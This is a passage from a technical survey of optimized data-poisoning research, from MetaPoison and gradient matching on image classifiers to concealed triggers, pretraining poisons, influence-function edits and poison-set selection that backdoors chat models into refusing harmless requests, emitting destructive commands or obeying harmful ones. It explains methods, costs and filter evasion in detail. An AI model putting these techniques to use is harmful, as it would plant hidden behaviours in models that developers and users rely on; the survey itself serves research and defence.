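Three years later, *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) got much better results with a narrower goal. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In a typical attack, they altered 500 photographs of dogs so that a network trained from scratch would classify one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. They kept the correct labels on the dog photographs, recoloured them slightly, and adjusted each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

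Earlier clean-label attacks relied on feature collision, which works when the victim fine-tunes a network whose internal representations the attacker already knows. A victim who trains from scratch starts without such representations, and feature collision never succeeded when the team tried it in that setting.

MetaPoison averages its two-step derivatives over 24 surrogate networks because poisons made with a single surrogate fitted that network's current weights and failed on others. After each update of the poison, the attacker trains every surrogate for another epoch. When a surrogate finishes its training, the attacker replaces it with a new random network. Replacing finished surrogates raised the success rate from 51% to 60%.

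The number of unrolled steps mattered less. One was too few, but two to nine all worked about equally well. Huang and colleagues argue that an exact derivative through one training run would overfit to that run's random choices. If so, an attacker with a fixed amount of compute may do better by computing many rough estimates from different networks than one exact metagradient.

When the attacker poisoned 1% of the data, 40–90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. An attack succeeded if the victim gave the target the label the attacker wanted. Poisons made with one architecture often worked on others. They also worked on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose users can't see its architecture or training method. More than 15% of attacks there succeeded with 0.5% of the data poisoned. The method was much weaker at lowering overall accuracy,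 adding only a few percentage points of error.

Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison requires 8,893 epochs of training. This was practical on CIFAR-10, where Huang and colleagues needed about six hours on one GPU to make 500 poisons. For ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days.

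### Witches' Brew: one trained network

Gradient matching reduced that estimate to less than four GPU-hours. In the example of the bird and the dogs, the attacker keeps the dog images' correct labels and adjusts their pixels until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient the bird image would produce if it were labeled "dog".

Geiping and colleagues' method needs only one network, while MetaPoison needed 24. To explain why one is enough, they start from an attacker who can add the bird to the training data with the label "dog". That example would give the desired gradient at every stage of training, whatever the network's parameters. The altered dogs are a disguised substitute for it. Gradient sizes vary too much for the altered dogs to match the size of that example's gradient throughout training, so the method matches only its direction.

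The team also proves that every training step the victim takes lowers the attacker's loss if the steps are small enough and the angle between the victim's training gradient and the attacker's gradient stays below 90 degrees by some fixed margin. They do not prove that the attack achieves this alignment throughout training, but they support it empirically. In a poisoned training run, the average alignment stayed positive from beginning to end, whereas in a clean run it started positive and then turned negative.

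The first version of the attack had a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10, but this fell to 32.5% when the victim randomly cropped and flipped the training images, which is standard practice. The success rate rose back to 91% when the attacker also applied random crops and flips while computing the poison, and differentiated through them. This was as effective as using an ensemble of eight networks and required no extra computation.

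One network was not enough when the victim used a very different architecture. On a public benchmark with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and changes of at most 8 levels, the success rates were:

| Attack | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Gradient matching, one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
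| Gradient matching, two networks of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding more surrogate networks of the same type did not improve the attack on VGG11, but including VGG11 among the surrogates more than quadrupled the attack's success. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture, or can guess a few candidates, therefore has a considerable advantage.

On ImageNet, the attack compromised a ResNet-34 by altering 0.1% of the images, again by at most 8 levels per pixel. With half as many altered images, it succeeded against a ResNet-18 in 80% of cases, though this was tested on only ten targets, with one victim network for each. The attacker had more control than these percentages suggest. The attack alters only images from the class that the attacker wants the victim to assign to the target, and one class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet. Altering 0.1% of the images therefore means changing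 nearly every training image of one class, such as Labrador retrievers.

*Witches' Brew* calls this "industrial scale" poisoning in its subtitle, which was fair in 2020. A ResNet-18 has about 12 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the 13-billion-parameter language model discussed earlier.

The attack also exposed a weakness in existing defenses. Many looked for outliers, partly because feature collision leaves poisons in unusual positions in the network's internal representation. Geiping and colleagues tested such a filter with 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class poisoned. Of the roughly 500 images it removed, 248 were poisons, compared with about 200 expected from random removal. Differentially private training, which adds noise to gradients to limit the influence of any single example, did better, but bringing the attack's success rate below 15% reduced ordinary accuracy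 by more than 20 percentage points.

### Lowering accuracy across the board

Reducing a network's accuracy on all inputs remained difficult because the clean examples counteract the poison by training the network toward the right answers. In March 2025, Engstrom and colleagues showed that exact metagradients could be used to do it. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. The attacker started from the original images, used REPLAY to compute a metagradient through the whole training run, changed the images to increase the loss on held-out data, and repeated the process with a newly initialized network.

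Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on the clean data. The strongest earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered accuracy by less than one point in the same setting. That attack picks bad parameters, then computes poisons that make the training gradient at those parameters close to zero. Training would stay at those parameters if it reached them, but it may never do so. The developers of Gradient Cancelling had reported larger drops, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that every poison be a valid image.

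The 14-point drop applies to a network that the team had modified to make its metagradients useful. When they put the same poisons into an ordinary network's training data, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the damage therefore carried over, and this 10.2-point drop is more relevant to an outside attacker.

The attacker in this experiment, however, could give the altered images any valid pixel values, whether or not they still looked like the originals, and could also change their labels. MetaPoison pursued the same goal but had to keep the labels correct and the changes small, so its weaker result does not show how much the exact derivative contributed. The new poisons also beat Gradient Cancelling, but that attack is optimized too, so the comparison does not show how much better they were than good heuristic poisons.

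An older result shows why that second comparison matters. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, attacked linear classifiers without solving the bilevel problem. Their method, BetaPoisoning, mixes a few real images of one class and gives the mixture the label of another class. An algorithm adjusts the mixture to place it where images of the first class are most densely concentrated. The poison is heuristic because the algorithm never estimates its effect on the trained model.

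On two-class problems from the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, BetaPoisoning did about as much damage as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the classifier had weak regularization (a penalty that keeps its parameters small). It was also much faster, making 75 poisons against logistic regression on frogs and ships in 9 seconds, compared with more than four and a half hours for the bilevel attack. In a two-dimensional example, the bilevel objective favoured a corner far from the data, while BetaPoisoning put its poison in the middle of a class.

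These tests used only linear models and only 300 or 400 clean training images, with poisons making up as much as 20% of the data, so the same rule may not work on a deep network. But they do show that random mislabelling, the usual baseline in the early experiments, is too weak, because an optimized attack can beat it easily and still be no better than a well-chosen rule.

### Where optimization helped, and what carries over to language models

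Optimization made the clearest difference when the attacker wanted one particular error and had to leave the labels correct. An attacker who controlled the labels could have added the target image with the wrong label, which is the starting point for gradient matching. Optimization achieved a similar effect with images that a human checker would accept.

The quality of the optimization also mattered. Feature collision optimizes its poisons too, but its success against networks trained from scratch depended on their depth. When Geiping and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 levels per pixel, two versions of feature collision succeeded in 52.5% and 79% of attempts against a six-layer network. Against an 18-layer network, with changes of up to 16 levels, both succeeded less than 4% of the time, while gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time. For deeper networks, stopping feature collision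 is therefore a much easier test of a defense than stopping gradient matching.

The evidence is more mixed for attacks on overall accuracy. Against linear classifiers, a simple rule worked as well as optimization. Engstrom and colleagues compared two optimized attacks on a deep network, and the one that used exact metagradients reduced accuracy far more, but how it compares with a strong heuristic is unknown. None of the main experiments in this section optimized a backdoor with a reusable trigger, which a few hundred handwritten documents can be enough to create in a language model.

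In 2017 it looked as though convolutional networks might resist optimized poisons, but by 2020 a better method, with a different goal, was succeeding against larger ones. An attack on a language model could likewise fail because the optimization was poor, so a failure would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

The success rates do not carry over to language-model pretraining. The image attackers had the victim's clean training set, or a public network trained on it. They also controlled a far larger share of the data than an outsider could expect to control in pretraining. In a run of 260 billion tokens, 0.05% would be 130 million tokens, about 500 times as much text as 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The attacker's goal was usually to change one label, whereas a language model's output is a long sequence of choices. Researchers have since applied gradient matching to text, where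 the attacker cannot make the tiny changes that hid the image poisons.

Repetition may be the most important difference between these experiments and language model pretraining. Huang and colleagues trained each victim network for 200 epochs, so it trained on the 500 altered dog images 100,000 times in total, and each exposure needed only a slight effect. During crafting, two training steps on the poisons were not enough, on average, to change the target's label, but the effect built up over the full run. Language model pretraining often passes through its data about once, so each poisoned document is used only about once. Documents that openly show the desired behaviour can work under those conditions, but the image experiments cannot show whether disguised ones would.

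## Experiments that optimized poisons for language models

Several teams have optimized poisons for text since 2020, and one has tested such poisons in pretraining from scratch. All of them had to deal with the fact that a token, unlike a pixel value, can't change by a small amount.

### Turning a gradient into text

A language model looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which holds one list of numbers per token. A gradient shows which way to move an embedding, but the attacker can use only embeddings already in the table. During training, each token is also both context for later tokens and the correct answer for the model to predict from earlier ones, so replacing one token changes the training gradient in several places.

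One approach is to rank the possible replacements. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $e_v$ is the embedding of a candidate $v$, then swapping them changes the attacker's loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{adv}} \approx (e_v - e_i)^{\top} \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial e_i}$$

Because these scores are only rough, the attacker usually takes the most promising candidates and tests each one.

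Another approach, called relaxation, lets each position hold a blend of tokens during optimization. The model receives the weighted average $\sum_v \pi_v e_v$, where the weights $\pi_v$ sum to 1. The attacker can adjust the weights by tiny amounts and converts each blend into a real token at the end.

That last conversion can lose much of what the optimization gained. Suppose three tokens have the one-number embeddings 0, 3 and 10, and the attacker's loss is lowest at 6. A blend of 40% of the first token and 60% of the third gives exactly 6. Rounding to the token with the larger share gives 10, which is 4 away from the best value, while the second token is only 3 away.

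The Gumbel-Softmax trick narrows this gap. The attacker stores a score $\Psi_v$ for each token, adds random noise $g_v$, and computes the weights as

$$\pi_v = \frac{\exp\big((\Psi_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\Psi_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and which token that is varies with the noise. The optimizer therefore works with blends that resemble the text the attacker will sample. But if the temperature is too low, the gradients become too erratic to follow.

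### Concealing a trigger in fine-tuning data

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used the ranking approach in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They considered the bilevel problem intractable to solve directly, so they followed MetaPoison and unrolled a single training step. They averaged gradients over models trained from different random seeds and stopped at different epochs, to keep the poisons from depending on one model's weights. At each update, they tested the 50 best-scoring tokens for a position and kept the best one. They evaluated the finished poisons by training new models on them.

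They wanted to turn an ordinary phrase, such as a film title, into a trigger without using any of its tokens in the poison. They started from a direct injection, such as a negative sentence about the film labelled "positive", and replaced tokens until none of the trigger's tokens remained. A developer who noticed the problem and searched the data for the title would not find the poisoned examples.

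This starting point also allowed a fair comparison between direct and concealed poisons. In a sentiment classifier's training set of 67,439 examples, 50 direct injections made the classifier misjudge every negative test sentence that contained the trigger, the film title. With 50 concealed poisons, it misjudged 49% of these sentences. Ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any of these experiments.

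Concealment reduced the attack's success on other tasks too. The team trained a translation model from scratch on about 160,000 sentence pairs, trying to make it translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". Direct injection worked every time with more than 30 poisons, while concealed poisons worked a little over 40% of the time with up to 150. The team also fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments. With 150 concealed poisons, nearly 20% of its continuations about a particular phone were negative.

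The poisons often read badly, so Wallace and colleagues ranked the sentiment data by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Inspecting the 622 examples with the highest perplexity, out of 6,970, found 18 of the 50 poisons, whereas inspecting the same number at random would have found four or five. The other 32 were missed, partly because many genuine film reviews are also oddly written.

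### Pretraining from scratch on optimized poisons

Bouaziz and colleagues applied the same idea to pretraining in *Winter Soldier*, which first appeared in June 2025. They framed the attack as a tool for data owners. An owner adds poisons to a dataset before publishing it, then checks whether someone else's model has learned a secret that could only have come from those poisons.

Each secret has a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one, five or ten random tokens. The attacker applies the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew* to a trained surrogate, with the full secret as the target instead of the mislabelled bird image, and adjusts the poisons' tokens using the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. For each secret, the team made 64 poisons of 256 tokens each (about 16,000 tokens in total) and scattered repeated copies through the training data.

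The experiments tested the poisons on new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The two smaller models trained on 5 billion tokens and the largest on 10 billion, and less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. At those rates, each poison appeared a few dozen times at most, compared with 200 times in MetaPoison. Disguised poisons can therefore work without as much repetition as in the image experiments, at least for this goal.

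#### What the p-value measures

The headline result is that the team could detect the secret in the 1.4-billion-parameter model with a p-value of about $10^{-55}$. The test counts how many response tokens are among the model's 20 most likely guesses. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the poisons would include any given secret token with a probability of $20/49{,}136$, or about 1 in 2,500. For $m$ secret tokens, the probability of at least $k$ matches is

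$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{m} \binom{m}{j} q^{\,j} (1-q)^{m-j}, \qquad q = \frac{20}{49{,}136}$$

The test used four secrets, each with a five-token response, for 20 tokens in total. A p-value near $10^{-55}$ corresponds to about 17 matches. Even five matches would give a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-13}$.

The tiny p-value is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the poisons, which is what a data owner wants to know, but weaker evidence of a useful backdoor. An attacker usually needs the model to write the response, and a token can be among the model's top 20 predictions without ever being the first.

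#### Comparison with heuristic poisons

On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the pairwise heuristic, which scatters pairs of secret tokens through random text, reached a p-value of only about 0.002. On the 360-million-parameter model, with four one-token responses, the optimized poisons reached $10^{-14}$, roughly the value when all four tokens are in the top 20. The pairwise heuristic did no better than $10^{-4}$ there.

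Both were less effective than inserting the whole secret, so optimization was useful here only for keeping the secret out of the data. A stronger indirect heuristic might have narrowed the optimized poisons' lead. Other researchers have taught models a text with overlapping fragments of it. Bouaziz and colleagues argue that optimized poisons need a far lower poison rate than such methods, but their indirect baseline was the pairwise heuristic.

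#### Model size, transfer and poison count

Larger models learned the secrets better. At a poison rate of 0.003%, the share of secret tokens in the top 20 was 20%, 80% and 100% for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. The largest model also trained on twice as much data, and therefore twice as many poisoned tokens, which may explain part of its result.

The poisons also transferred between model sizes. For a 135-million-parameter victim, Bouaziz and colleagues report p-values of about $8 \times 10^{-4}$, $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3 \times 10^{-11}$ when the surrogate had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They conclude that larger surrogates make more effective poisons. The test gives these p-values when one, two and three of the four secret tokens, respectively, are in the top 10, so the trend may be real but rests on very few tokens. In a separate test where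 the victim used a different tokenizer, 59% of the secret tokens were still in its top 20.

The number of poisoned tokens seemed to matter more than the rate. When the team doubled the training data twice while keeping the amount of poison fixed, the share of secret tokens in the 360-million-parameter model's top 20 stayed at 25% after the first doubling and fell to 20% after the second. They estimate that the attack needs around 120,000 poisoned tokens. This fits the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found for direct injection, where 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The two totals don't show which kind of poison is more efficient, because recalling a few tokens is a different goal from producing gibberish on command. Results also varied a good deal. A model of the same size, trained at the same poison rate and on the same amount of data, scored 80% in the main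 comparison and 25% in this test.

The secrets survived another billion tokens of training on clean text. That text came from the same sources as the pretraining data, so the test doesn't show whether the secrets would survive instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

#### Cost and filtering

The experiments took about 2,000 GPU-hours in total, or about $4,000 at $2 an hour. Gradient matching is as cheap as estimated, and a serious attacker could easily afford a larger trial.

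The poisons were easy to spot. The optimization did not reward fluent text, and it produced jumbled word fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf quality classifier on the poisons, and it rated every one as low quality. The team had added them to an already filtered corpus, so the victim models trained on text that a careful developer would probably have removed.

The attacker could require the poison to be fluent, though this would weaken it by an unknown amount. Optimized text in general may be harder to filter than these examples. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), for instance, describes a method that optimizes token replacements on a surrogate model and is designed to resist data-poisoning defenses.

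### Editing existing documents with influence functions

An attacker could also leave the number of documents unchanged and make small edits to existing ones. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, use influence functions to choose the edits. Suppose the training loss is an average over $n$ documents, and the attacker moves a small amount of weight $\epsilon$ from a document $z$ to an edited version $z + \delta$. Implicit differentiation then gives

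$$\frac{d\theta^{\star}}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\Big(\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(z+\delta;\theta^{\star}) - \nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(z;\theta^{\star})\Big)$$

Each document has a weight of $1/n$, so replacing it completely means setting $\epsilon = 1/n$. If the edit is small, the difference between the two gradients is approximately $[\nabla_z \nabla_{\theta}\,\ell]\,\delta$. Let $f$ measure the behaviour the attacker wants to increase. The edit then changes it by about

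$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_{\theta} f^{\top} H^{-1} \big[\nabla_z \nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(z;\theta^{\star})\big]\,\delta$$

The attacker computes $v = H^{-1}\nabla_{\theta} f$ once, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature $H$, and reuses it for every document. The best direction for an edit is $-\tfrac{1}{n}\nabla_z \langle \nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(z;\theta^{\star}), v\rangle$, and computing it takes one more differentiation per document. The attacker follows this direction in small steps and pulls the edit back whenever it exceeds a set size.

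The fitted line shows that this approximation can fail for large changes. The poison at (3, 3) leaves the slope at 1. If its input moves left while its label stays at 3, the formula predicts that the slope will rise by 1/6 per unit. Moving the input to 2.9 raises the slope by 0.017, as predicted. Moving it to 0 should raise the slope to 1.5, but the refitted slope is still 1, because a point with an input of zero has no effect on a line through the origin. Replacing a token can be more like this large move than like the small one, which resembles a slight change to a pixel.

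#### Results on images

Rosser and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network on 45,000 images for ten epochs, edited the 100 images that appeared to lower the target label's probability the most, and reran only the tenth epoch. The edits were too slight to notice. In all 2,000 trials, the probability of the target label rose, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of trials in which the target was the network's top prediction rose from 10% to 37%.

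The starting figure is 10% because the team paired each of 200 test images with all ten labels, including the one the network already predicted. In the other 1,800 trials, the attack changed the prediction to the target label 547 times (30%).

Direct injection replaced training images with copies of the test image carrying the target label. Infusion had a larger effect than one copy and generally a smaller effect than 100, although it matched 100 copies in some trials. Edits made for one architecture had a weaker and less consistent effect on another.

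The effect was also strongest after one epoch of retraining, and generally shrank as the team moved the starting point back towards a full ten-epoch run from scratch. The derivation assumes that the model stays close to its old parameters, and a longer run gives it more time to move away. Gradient matching had already worked in the harder setting in 2020, against victim models trained from scratch.

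#### Results on text

The next test used a transformer with 4.8 million parameters that had learned to encode short strings by shifting each letter a given number of places. The attacker wanted the model to apply a different shift from the one in the prompt. During retraining, the team added the optimized changes directly to the embeddings without rounding them to tokens, which they acknowledge a real attacker couldn't do.

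Even with that advantage, the attack had trouble changing confident predictions. In one example, the target shift gained more probability than any other wrong answer, but the model still strongly preferred the correct one. Across 1,517 pairs of shifts, success depended on the size of the alphabet and the gap between the two shifts. With 26 letters, the model was more vulnerable when the gap shared a factor with 26. With 29 letters, a prime number, the model had no such weak spots, and the attack was less successful overall. Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies tendencies a model already has.

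Their last test used real tokens and a language model with 8 million parameters, trained for about nine epochs on TinyStories, a dataset of 2.12 million simple stories with about 414 million tokens. The goal was to make the model predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". The team relaxed the tokens into continuous values, optimized them and rounded them back to real tokens, changing about 19 tokens in each of 100 stories. They then reran the last 1,000 of roughly 300,000 training steps.

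The edits usually raised the target animal's probability relative to the correct animal's, and by more than they raised the probabilities of the eight other animals. However, the target became more likely than the correct animal at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. The comparison with direct injection covered only images, so it is unclear how many openly written stories would have had the same effect.

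Rosser and colleagues attribute the weak results on text to errors in the influence estimates and to the difficulty of optimizing tokens. They say there is no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive full pretraining or later training.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues did make optimized poisons work in a full pretraining run, but their goal was easier. Their secret prompts were random tokens that appeared nowhere else, so no clean document trained the model to respond differently. The TinyStories attack had to override a prediction that thousands of clean stories reinforced. It also had to leave about 90% of each document unchanged, while the *Winter Soldier* optimizer could choose every token. These differences may explain more of the gap in results than the choice between gradient matching and influence functions.

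### Training a model to write the poison

The attacker can also optimize a model that writes whole documents, rather than edit individual tokens. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, did this with exact metagradients. A generator model writes a batch of documents, and a target model trains on them. Each document's reward is its metagradient, which measures how much the result would have improved if that document had counted slightly more in training. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write documents like those with high rewards. One training run provides a reward for every document in the batch, so the attacker doesn't have to train a separate model to score each dataset.

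Thrush and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, this procedure approximately follows the true gradient for the generator. Their error bound grows with the learning rate times the number of training steps, so it guarantees little for a long pretraining run.

They chose odd goals to test how much control the method gave them. In one experiment, the generator paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2 continued pretraining on 98,304 of those paraphrases over 96 steps. After 200 rounds of optimization, the paraphrases changed a small patch of GPT-2's weights so that the signs of the changes formed a scannable QR code. When the team repeated the experiment with a simpler picture, the paraphrases still looked ordinary.

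They also used the simpler picture to test how much of training the metagradient had to cover. Only a generator that had learned from metagradients through all 96 steps produced a perfect image, and it took two attempts. The choice of optimizer mattered even more. Metagradients through Adam worked, while those through plain gradient descent failed at every learning rate they tried. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient reduces to the dot product of the document's gradient and the target's gradient, which is close to what gradient matching uses. An attacker who ignores the victim's optimizer may therefore miss poisons that would work, although *Winter Soldier* shows that gradient alignment is enough for some goals.

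In another experiment, the goal was to make the target model predict a particular 32-character identifier. The generator was prompted only to paraphrase, but it learned to write the identifier itself, which is direct injection. Showing the behaviour openly may be the best way to teach it unless the attacker's objective rules that out. This would also explain why direct injection beat the concealed poisons of Wallace and colleagues and of Bouaziz and colleagues, who both ruled it out.

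Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use the method to craft subtle poisons, but in their experiments the researchers had far more control than an outsider would have. In these runs, the target model trained only on the generator's documents, with no clean data to dilute them. The experiments with several training steps used only GPT-2, and those with the newer Llama 3.2 used a single step.

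### Choosing the best set of poisons

An attacker poisoning fine-tuning data may not need gradients, because each run can require so few resources that they can try hundreds of poison sets and keep the best. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Pick Your Poison* on models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and on one much smaller model. Most of their poisons look like direct injections, pairing a trigger with the unwanted answer. The set is still an optimized poison because an algorithm chose which examples to include based on their measured effect.

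A pool of 900 examples contains about $10^{21}$ different sets of nine. The team's method, SAILS, first fine-tunes the victim on 500 random sets and measures how well each one works. It then trains a small text model to predict a set's success from its contents. In each further round, this predictor scores 500,000 new sets, and the attacker tests ten of them (mostly the highest-scoring) and adds the results to the predictor's training data.

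The team compared selection methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with two to five poisons among 100 or 200 clean examples. The table shows how often each backdoor worked on new inputs. In the "best of 1,500" rows, every method had the same number of fine-tuning runs.

| How the attacker chose the poisons | Refuse harmless requests | Output a destructive command | Agree to harmful requests |
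|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average set | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| At random, best of 1,500 sets | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| By gradient alignment, best of 10 sets | 25% | 32% | 12% |
| By the strongest influence estimate, best of 1,500 sets | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| SAILS, 1,500 runs | 72% | 92% | 67% |

Gradient alignment did no better overall than an average random set, even though the attacker had tested ten sets and kept the best. One reason is that these scores rate each example separately, while the examples affect one another in training. In the refusal task, the team built sets by adding one example at a time. The best of these had no effect with two examples, but worked 33% of the time with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example had no effect.

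Optimizing harder for an unreliable score also made some attacks less effective. In tests on a smaller model, Muhamed and colleagues chose the examples with the highest influence scores from a pool of 50,000 instead of 900. The scores rose, but the success rate fell from 36% to 16%. They also rewrote poisons token by token to increase their scores on the Llama model. This raised the success rate from 38% to 69% on the refusal task but left it between 9% and 13% on the other two, although the scores could roughly double.

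The largest victim was Kimi-K2.5, which has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The team had only API access, so they could fine-tune the model but not see its weights or gradients. After 200 fine-tuning runs, SAILS found a set of two poisons that worked 72% of the time when mixed with 200 clean examples. The average random set worked 16% of the time, and the best of 200 random sets worked 46% of the time.

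These attackers knew the clean data, or something close to it, and the datasets were tiny. When the team doubled the clean data, success with the chosen sets fell to zero under full-batch training, although some runs with ordinary small batches still reached up to 71%. Sets chosen for the Llama model beat random ones on six of nine other models for two of the tasks, and on four of the nine for the third. The method is also hard to extend to pretraining, because each of the hundreds of trials would be a pretraining run.

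Researchers have also used gradient-based attacks on larger models during fine-tuning. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) describes a method that averages the gradients of a set of harmful examples and uses the average to guide edits to a poison's instruction, context and response. The main experiments fine-tuned chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a transfer test used one with 70 billion.

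### How far the experiments reach

The 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Winter Soldier* appears to be the largest pretrained from scratch with optimized poisons by late 2026. It was trained on 10 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what a large developer might use. The fine-tuning experiments used much larger models, but some of them used only a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

| Work | Largest model in the test shown | Training data | What the team trained on the poison | Effect | Comparison with direct injection | Filters |
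|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | RoBERTa Base sentiment classifier | 67,439 short examples | Full fine-tuning | 49% success with 50 poisons, for one trigger | Weaker (100% for direct injection) | Perplexity check found 18 of 50 after 9% of the data |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens | Full pretraining from scratch | About 17 of 20 secret tokens in the top 20 guesses | Weaker | Quality classifier caught every poison |
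| Rosser and colleagues, text | 8 million parameters | 414 million tokens, about nine times over | Last 1,000 steps | About 0.1% of predictions flipped | Tested only on images, where 100 copies usually did better | No test |
| Thrush and colleagues | GPT-2 | 98,304 paraphrases | 96 steps of continued pretraining | QR code in the weights | No direct equivalent for a pattern in weights | No test, but similar paraphrases looked ordinary |
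| Muhamed and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5, 1 trillion parameters | 200 clean examples | Fine-tuning through an API | 72% success with two poisons | Stronger than random direct injections (16% on average) | Poisons openly show the behaviour |

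## Evidence from data selection, where the same gradients are computed

Developers who want the training data that will produce the best model face the same bilevel problem as an attacker. In their version, the loss on a target task replaces the attacker's loss, and a weight $w_i$ on each existing example replaces the poison:

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta^{\star}(w)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{\star}(w) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i w_i\, \ell(x_i; \theta)$$

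A weight of 0 removes an example, and a weight of 2 counts it twice. Better training data has commercial value, and researchers have studied how to select it with larger models and more text than were used in the pretraining experiments on optimized poisons. Their results are evidence of what an attacker could compute.

### Choosing data with exact metagradients

Engstrom and colleagues, who used metagradients to lower the accuracy of image classifiers, also used them to choose training data. For each example, they computed the derivative of the target loss with respect to a weight on that example late in training. A negative derivative means that more of that example would lower the loss. Based on the sign of the derivative, they added or removed one copy of some of the examples, retrained the model, and repeated the process.

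The metagradient method was first tested on DataComp, a competition in which the organizers fix the training recipe and the entrants choose the data. In the smallest version, entrants select from 12.8 million captioned images to train CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The score is an average over 38 tasks. The metagradient method beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten training on the unfiltered data.

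In the second test, the team chose instruction data for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights. Training on the chosen data instead of all 270,679 examples raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7% on a reasoning benchmark and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a knowledge benchmark. LESS, an earlier selection method, gained nothing on the reasoning benchmark and about half a percentage point on the knowledge benchmark. The optimization also overfitted, which is unsurprising because it adjusted 270,679 counts to reduce the loss on 23 target examples for one benchmark and 57 for the other.

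### Three ways to reduce the cost

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, call solving the full problem "computationally infeasible". They did compute individual derivatives through a complete training run of 234 steps on 30,000 examples. To go further, they reduced the computation in three ways.

The first was to replace the separate weights with a rule. An existing embedding model turns each training example into 4,608 numbers, and the rule computes a weight from them using 4,609 adjustable parameters. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, and the rule can also weight examples that arrive later.

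The second was to divide training into segments, usually ten. After each segment, the team differentiated back to the segment's start, updated the weights and continued training. This provides ten updates per run instead of one, but each derivative ignores what happens in later segments. Very short segments worked much worse, although two steps had been enough for MetaPoison.

The third economy was to learn the weights on a small model and use them to train larger ones.

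The team tested these ideas on reward models, using 155,577 human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The goal was to predict expert or verified judgements about science, mathematics and code. With a separate weight for each example and ten segments, a reward model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B reached a test loss of 0.578. The best of the selection methods they compared, TRAK, reached 0.619. A model that gave both answers a 50% chance would score 0.693, and ordinary training did only slightly better than that, at about 0.68. (A separate comparison in the same work gives 0.663 for ordinary training and 0.557 with weights.)

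Weights learned on the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without any further metagradients. With a pool of 77,000 preferences, the method reached a test loss of 0.635 after 58 GPU-hours, which comes to a little over $100 at $2 an hour.

### Avoiding second derivatives

Metagradients are expensive partly because they require differentiating through gradients. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, avoid this by turning the nested problem into a single problem with a penalty:

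$$\min_{w,\,\theta} \; L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \lambda\Big(L_{\text{train}}(\theta; w) - \min_{u} L_{\text{train}}(u; w)\Big)$$

The model $u$ is trained only on the selected data, while $\theta$ also learns from the target task. The bracket measures how much worse $\theta$ fits the selected data than $u$ does. A large $\lambda$ penalizes that gap heavily, so $\theta$ has to stay close to a model that the selected data could have produced.

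The derivative with respect to the weight on example $i$ is proportional to $\ell(x_i;\theta) - \ell(x_i;u)$, so computing it requires only the two models' losses. An example's weight should rise if its loss is lower under the model trained on the target task than under the other model.

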